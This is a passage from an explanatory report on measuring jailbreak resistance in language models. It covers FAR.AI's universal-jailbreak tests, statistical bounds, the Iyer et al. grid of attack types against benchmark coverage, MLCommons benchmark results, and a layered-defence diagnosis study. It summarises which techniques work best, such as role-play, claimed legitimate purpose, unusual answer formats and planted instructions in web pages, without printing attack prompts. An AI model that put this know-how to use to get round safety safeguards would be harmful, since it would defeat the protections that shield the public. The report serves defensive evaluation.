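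The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it even with the same safeguards. The bound is $14,200 for Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok and Gemini in biology, despite different prices per attempt, so it can't be used to rank these safeguards. FAR.AI's claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold compares a measured cost with this bound. By the second method alone, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 69-fold for cyber requests and 139-fold for chemical requests, and it could be far larger.

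None of these figures include the labour of building the toolkit. They also don't reflect how useful the answers were, because FAR.AI didn't check their accuracy. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work by Anthropic researchers that found almost no loss in recent models.

### What zero successes in 1,000 can rule out

None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were drawn independently and uniformly from all combinations, the zero-failure formula used earlier for regression tests gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks for this model. The share for Grok was 6.3%.

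But 0.3% of 10^8 combinations is still 300,000. Given the sample, the number that work could be anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands, and an attacker needs only one. To lower the bound to one in a million, FAR.AI would need about 3 million attacks with no successes, which would cost roughly $11 million at the average price of its search on Grok. Even then, up to 100 working combinations could remain.

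The sampling also wasn't quite uniform. FAR.AI sampled about 43 attacks for each core strategy, even though some strategies probably allow many more valid combinations than others. The 0.3% bound therefore applies to an average that weights every strategy equally, not to the share of all combinations.

The difference could be large. Suppose one strategy accounts for 30% of all valid combinations, and 5% of its combinations are universal jailbreaks. Then at least 1.5% of the whole set works, five times the bound. Yet there would still be about an 11% chance (0.95^43) that all 43 attacks using this strategy fail. For any single strategy, 43 failures only show that fewer than about 7% of its combinations work.

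A uniform sample can also miss the attacks people are most likely to try. If each of the 21 augmentations had a 50% chance of inclusion, a typical attack would contain ten or eleven, and fewer than one in a thousand would contain three or fewer. A person is more likely to combine two or three techniques than ten. The expert-guided sample, which also found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, may compensate for this, but nobody can calculate a bound from it because the expert didn't choose at random.

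These results cover only the 67 techniques as FAR.AI defined them. FAR.AI sent every attack as an ordinary chat message and did not test agents that use tools.

### Estimating how many successes come from new families

With Good-Turing estimation, testers can use the jailbreaks they have found to learn about those they haven't found yet. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen.

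Suppose a red-teaming campaign produces 200 successful jailbreaks, and the testers sort them into families according to the technique used. Thirty of the successes belong to families that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success comes from a new family is

(successes from families seen once) ÷ (all successes) = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 200 successes at random and treat it as the next one. It will look new if none of the other 199 belongs to its family, which is true of 30 of the 200.

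The estimate's margin of error also depends on how many families appear twice. With 20 such families, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 23%.

The estimate means that if the developer patches every family found so far, and each patch stops its whole family, about 15% of the attacks that would have succeeded without the patches will still succeed.

This depends on several assumptions:

- The successes are independent draws from the same distribution. If testers copy each other's tricks, popular families will appear more often and the estimate will be too low.
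- The system stays the same during the campaign. If the developer patches a family after its first success, that family can't appear a second time, and the estimate will be too high.
- The testers define the families in advance. If every combination of techniques counts as its own family, nearly all successes will look new. If only the core strategy counts, almost none will.
- Future attackers search in the same way as the testers. After a patch, they are likely to move to other techniques, so the real share of new families will probably be higher.

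The estimate also doesn't show how many families remain. The 15% could come from two common families that the testers happened to miss or from a thousand rare ones.

This method would be poorly suited to FAR.AI's results. The 23 core strategies are fixed, so a success from a 24th could never appear. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no successes to sort, so only the upper bound from the previous calculation is available for them. The method would work better for an open campaign in which people can try whatever they like.

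### Why GPT-5.6 Sol held here and failed elsewhere

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. The main difference is that FAR.AI's attacks were static, and even the follow-ups were fixed messages that didn't depend on the model's answer. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a long search against the live system, and it wanted to test thousands of combinations.

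An adaptive attacker can learn from failures. If a system has three independent layers and one attack in 100 gets past each, a random search would need about a million tries to get past all three. If the attacker can see which layer stopped each try, and can combine what works against each, about 300 tries may be enough. The institute's testers could see inside the safeguards, so they were closer to the second situation.

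According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's systems, while the institute's experts, who had extra access, often needed only hours. Gleave's figure is a rough judgement, and the people and tasks may have differed, but one would expect a gap this large if seeing inside the safeguards helps a lot.

Results on fixed attacks can't simply be scaled up to predict how a model will do against persistent ones. Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single prompts and longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. Its report, *Proprietary Problems*, gives nearly equal attack success rates on single prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%). In longer conversations, the rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in conversations than on single prompts. Help Net Security's *Frontier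 AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes that Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate on single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models in conversations.

Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the attack success rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, so an attacker who can choose a lower setting may find the model even easier to break.

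### Newer models and the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's July results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The nonprofit plans to update its leaderboard with each major release. Until it tests a new model, the previous version's result is weak evidence of how the new model will perform, as the results for the two versions of Grok show.

Other tests give some idea of what has changed, though their scores aren't comparable with FAR.AI's. In August, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), from the security company F5, ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards, but only a repeat of FAR.AI's test would show whether the jailbreaks for chemical weapons and explosives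 still work.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models with both single-prompt and longer attacks. It reports the chance that one attempt gets harmful help:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A single harmful answer is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, so these figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for earlier GPT models. But they don't show stronger safeguards for biology. All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the only domain in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had no universal jailbreak. This may only be because Gray Swan's biology attacks were harder to resist than its chemistry attacks.

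FAR.AI wants every new model to meet its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, whose first version covers the 67 techniques and their combinations. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found example of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of a problem, since other companies already stop the same attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure, and FAR.AI doesn't treat it as proof.

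Passing will probably become weaker evidence, because FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted findings and they can now train on the techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, but if it replaces all the techniques at once, new scores won't be comparable with old ones. It could keep some of the old techniques and add a set that no developer has seen.

Gray Swan's public competitions could supply such new techniques. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times. If Gray Swan sorted those successes into families, it could use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next success would belong to a new family. The estimate would probably be too low, because competitors tend to repeat tricks that have worked before.

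## Audits of what jailbreak benchmarks leave untested

FAR.AI's researchers drew their attacks from 67 techniques they had chosen, so they couldn't find weaknesses outside that set. One way to look for such gaps is to sort all known attacks into a grid and check which cells existing tests cover. In May 2026, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks did this for six public benchmarks and found no standard test for at least 18 of their grid's 24 cells. But many of those cells have little to do with refusals, and the figure varies greatly with the counting method.

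### A grid of known attacks

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, took 932 papers on attacks against language models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack in them that someone can carry out on a deployed model. This produced 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted into a taxonomy of 507 types. They added 106 of these types themselves, from other security literature or by reasoning about possible threats.

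The grid's rows show what the attacker wants, and its columns show which defence the attack gets around. Getting a model to write malware counts as forbidden output, while getting it to run malware counts as misuse of tools. "Planted instructions" means prompt injection through web pages, files or tool results. "Model internals" covers interference with the model's internal activity or its choice of the next word, which often requires access to the weights.

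The numbers in the table identify attack types, and the letters mark the cells that HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) cover. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test AI agents that come across planted instructions while working.

| Attacker's aim | Instruction override | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio, video | Planted instructions | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
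| Misuse of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together reach 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench covers only lightly. Iyer and colleagues' table shows that InjecAgent and AgentDojo reach the same two cells and that HarmBench shares none with them, although the text says that the three have no overlapping cells. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

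The largest gaps are the entire row for disrupted service and the entire column for model internals. In the disrupted-service row, one published attack made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks only whether the answer is harmful would count that attack as unsuccessful. In the model-internals column, an attack that interferes with the model's choice of words succeeded on 96% of AdvBench's harmful requests, while GCG, the string-searching algorithm in HarmBench, succeeded on 69%.

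For refusals, the most important gap may be the empty cell in the top row, which covers attacks where planted instructions lead a model to produce forbidden text, such as a jailbreak hidden in an uploaded document. Iyer and colleagues found no attack type for this cell. They explain that such an attack has to get past both the model's distrust of outside text and its safety training.

A zero in the table doesn't prove that no such attack exists. The cell for stealing information through planted instructions also contains zero types, yet InjecAgent has 544 test cases for it.

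### How reliable the sorting is

Experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications and judged 92.0% of them correct (95% confidence interval: 87.4% to 95.0%). Only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. Two experts independently sorted 115 attacks and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the same 200 attacks as Gemini and put 94.5% in the same row but only 80.5% in the same cell.

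Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks that a reviewer found in a sample of 13 papers, though it listed no false ones. All nine were lesser-known attacks. The collection of papers included only 8 of 26 relevant papers that an independent survey cited, although the taxonomy did cover the techniques from the other 18.

These errors affect the number of types in each cell more than the finding of 6 out of 24, because the researchers placed the benchmarks on the grid by hand. But placing a benchmark also takes judgement. For instance, they put one of HarmBench's attacks on images under obfuscation because their taxonomy had classified that technique there.

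### Choosing the denominator

HarmBench's attacks fall in 4 of the 24 cells (17%). Those four cells contain 364 of the 507 known attack types (72%), but HarmBench has only 18 attack methods, three of which are variants of GCG. Even if each method were a different type, HarmBench would include only about 5% of the 364.

All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 17% is the share of broad kinds of attack that the benchmark tests at all. The 72% shows that it concentrates on the kinds researchers have studied most. The 5% is the closest to testing coverage as the term is used here, with each attack type treated as a route.

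Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of attack types in a cell reflects how much researchers have studied it, not how dangerous it is. This is a good objection to the 72% figure, but counting cells doesn't measure danger either, since it gives a cell with two attack types the same weight as one with 125.

A developer should calculate coverage using only the cells that apply to its own system. A user of a hosted chatbot that has no tools can't access the model's internals or make it misuse tools. If the developer cares only about refusals, five cells in the top row remain, and HarmBench covers four of them, or 80%. For an agent that reads email and makes payments, HarmBench leaves most of the relevant cells untested.

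The grid also doesn't separate requests by subject. Biology, cybersecurity and fraud all share the top row, so testing persuasion on fraud requests fills the same cell as testing it on biology requests. This can hide large differences between subjects. For Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology but many in the other domains.

### A tested cell is not a secure cell

Some papers use "coverage" for the share of routes on which an attack succeeded, whereas testing coverage is the share of routes that testers tried. Suppose testers try 30 of the 60 routes from the earlier example and break the system on 6. Testing coverage is 50%, while the share of routes with a success is 10%. After the developer patches all six, the share with a success drops to zero, but testing coverage is still 50% and the other 30 routes are still untested. The testers could also have got a lower share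 of successes by trying fewer routes.

A tested cell may also still contain attacks that work. HarmBench's obfuscation cell holds 125 attack types, and testing about ten methods can't establish that a model resists all of them.

Duplicate names make a test suite look broader than it is. GCG appears under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated attack, has 11. If a developer collected 100 jailbreaks from the literature by name and 29 of them were GCG, the suite would contain only 72 techniques. One patch that stopped GCG would raise the pass rate by 29 percentage points.

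Merging too many attacks into one type causes the opposite problem. Iyer and colleagues have 60 types that each contain at least ten different attacks, and one type for altered images contains 126. A single test of that type would miss most of its variety.

### From MLCommons v0.5 to v0.7

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has spent a year trying to make claims about jailbreak coverage checkable. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2025, tested each system on plain harmful prompts and then on the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. The difference between the two safety scores, called the resilience gap, measures how much the jailbreaks weakened the system's safeguards.

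Version 0.5 grouped its attacks under informal labels, which made it hard to keep the mixture of attacks constant from one release to the next. For version 0.7, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, therefore built a taxonomy based on how a prompt gets around the safeguards. It has four families:

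- Perturbation changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a role.
- Composition and ordering depends on how the parts of the prompt fit together.

The attacks divide into 8 categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Each attack must go under exactly one mechanism, since filing it under two would let a single test fill two places on the grid. Version 0.7 therefore leaves out prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates. This could be a serious omission, because many of FAR.AI's successful attacks were combinations.

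The taxonomy also excludes long conversations, attacks in other languages and instructions planted in files or tool results. MLCommons stressed that version 0.7 was not a benchmark release and published no scores. The developers didn't yet know how accurate their automated judge was on each kind of attack, so they couldn't tell a weak safeguard from a judging error.

### The first full results

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* followed in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They implemented 12 attacks but dropped one because the judge couldn't handle it. That was the only attack in its category, so the results cover 7 of the 8 categories. The remaining 11 attacks can represent at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms, or 65%. They would probably fill three cells in the top row of Iyer and colleagues'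 grid, or 13% of all its cells.

Across all systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and changes in wording each succeeded less than 15% of the time.

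The gaps were largest for the kinds of harm that models refused most reliably when asked plainly. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. A developer who tested only plain requests would have thought these subjects were the best protected. But the low starting figures reflect only a few unsafe answers. The 1.56%, for example, is 3 out of 192.

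The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the drop doesn't show that models got safer. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero.

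Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain prompts. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. If the models were reacting to the disguise, they might also refuse harmless requests written in the same style, so the benchmark may test for such refusals separately in future.

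The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a perfectly safe system would then have scored 37.9% unsafe, twice the reported average under attack. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the typical answer, perhaps because they included fewer plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores.

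The human labels have limits too. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and largely agreed on whether each was unsafe, but one person labelled the other 819. Two of the benchmark's attacks didn't appear in the labelled set.

Maple and colleagues argue that the judge is still consistent enough to rank systems. That may be true when the differences between systems are large, but the judge's errors could vary with the attack and with each model's style of answering. Maple and colleagues withheld each system's results by type of harm because they couldn't give proper margins of error.

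The benchmark's attacks are secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking which mechanisms the benchmark covers, although authorised auditors can see the evidence. Version 1.0 doesn't test closed models, long conversations, images or agents with tools. Version 1.1 should have more attacks in every category, more human labels and a new judge.

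### Which layer of defence failed

A developer who knows that an attack worked still has to decide which layer to patch. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) proposes the Four-Checkpoint Framework for this purpose. It is a two-by-two grid that sorts safeguards by whether they examine the user's request or the model's answer, and by whether they look for suspicious words or harmful intent.

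They designed 13 techniques, each meant to get past one of the four resulting checkpoints, and applied them to 81 harmful prompts from public benchmarks. With the plain prompts included, this gave 1,104 tests for each of three models, or 3,312 in total. A grader scored every answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The table shows what they call the weighted attack success rate, which is the average score as a percentage of the maximum.

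| Type of prompt | Checkpoint it targets | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Disguised wording | Words in the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Claimed legitimate purpose | Intent of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Unusual answer format | Words in the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Defensive or historical angle | Intent of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

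Disguising the wording of requests hardly helped. Two of the three disguise techniques did worse than plain requests on every model, and Claude sometimes identified the trick in its response. This makes it more plausible that some of the negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark occur because models detect the disguise.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the safeguards on answers are the weakest. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never saw which layer let a prompt through and inferred it from the technique they had used. The prompts aimed at the safeguards on answers also claimed a legitimate purpose, so they may have succeeded mainly by getting past the safeguards on requests. They acknowledge this overlap. A developer can avoid the problem by recording what each layer decided, as OpenAI did when it let outside testers see which stage had blocked them.

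The scores may also exaggerate the harm. The weighted rate was 52.7%, but only 22.6% of answers complied fully. More than half of the weighted rate comes from answers the grader placed at level 2, meaning they gave most of the requested information. But many of the reworded prompts asked how to detect or investigate a crime. A good answer to such a question has to explain something about how the crime works, and refusing to answer might be over-refusal. Moussouris made much the same argument about the patch to Fable 5.

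Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and was also one of the models under test. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers. About half of the 309 combinations of prompt, technique and model that were checked changed score at least once over ten runs, though usually by only one level. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju consider single runs reliable enough for comparing checkpoints, but a pinned regression test would still need repeated runs.

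### Filling an empty row

Iyer and colleagues show how to plan a test for an empty cell, using attacks that disrupt a service through direct instructions as their example. They listed the 13 types of attack in that cell and collected published results for them. They found that a test would need to record tokens, delay and cost, which none of the six benchmarks does.

A team can do the same with its own regression suite. Suppose it runs an assistant that reads uploaded files and searches the web, and has 40 pinned tests. It finds that three of them duplicate others under different names, and places the remaining 37 on a grid:

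| Channel | Role-play | Disguised text | Claimed purpose | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Uploaded files | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Web results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tests fill 6 of the 12 cells, so coverage is 50%, but 31 of the 37 tests are in one row, and the row for web search is empty. Because the assistant can search the web, anyone who publishes a web page can put text in front of the model, so the team decides to test this row before the two empty cells for files. If the assistant couldn't search the web, the team would remove the row and coverage would be 6 of 8 cells, or 75%.

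To keep the initial effort low, the team starts by putting techniques it already knows into test web pages. Testing four techniques with two forbidden requests each, ten times per combination, takes 80 runs. The team also adds harmless pages written in the same style to check for over-refusal. Because the assistant can act on what it reads, the grader has to examine its searches as well as its text.

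Suppose disguised text works in 3 of 20 runs and the other techniques never work. Testing coverage has risen to 10 of 12 cells, or 83%. The team patches the route that worked and adds the successful prompt to its regression tests. The other three cells now count as tested, but 20 runs without a success only show that the average success rate is probably below 14%. The team might ask an expert to spend a day attacking through web pages, where it has the least evidence.

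### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

Even a full grid would omit attacks that don't exist yet. The audit gives an idea of how quickly new ones appear. Of the attacks that papers mentioned in the second half of 2023, they presented 26.9% as new. That share fell to 14.7% in the second half of 2024 and rose to 20.4% by early 2026. The true shares may be higher because Gemini tended to miss lesser-known attacks.

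A fixed list of attacks will therefore go out of date quickly, but a grid should last longer because most new attacks are variations on known types. After checking for false claims, Iyer and colleagues counted 1,133 attacks as new, but only 401 of their 507 types contain any attack from the papers. At most 401 of the new attacks can be the first of their type, so at least 732, or nearly two thirds, belong to a type that already existed. Attacks that introduced a new type account for at most about 6% of all 6,366 mentions.

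This is partly because the researchers designed the taxonomy to fit the same papers. A fairer test would be to freeze the taxonomy, sort the next year's attacks into it, and count how many don't fit. The patching experiments suggest that training on varied attacks may offer some protection against those that don't fit, but no taxonomy can measure how much.

The team in the example could add a row for attacks that fit nowhere else and date every coverage figure. If several attacks in that row work the same way, they need a column of their own. The column's other cells will start empty, so the team's testing coverage will fall even though the assistant hasn't changed.
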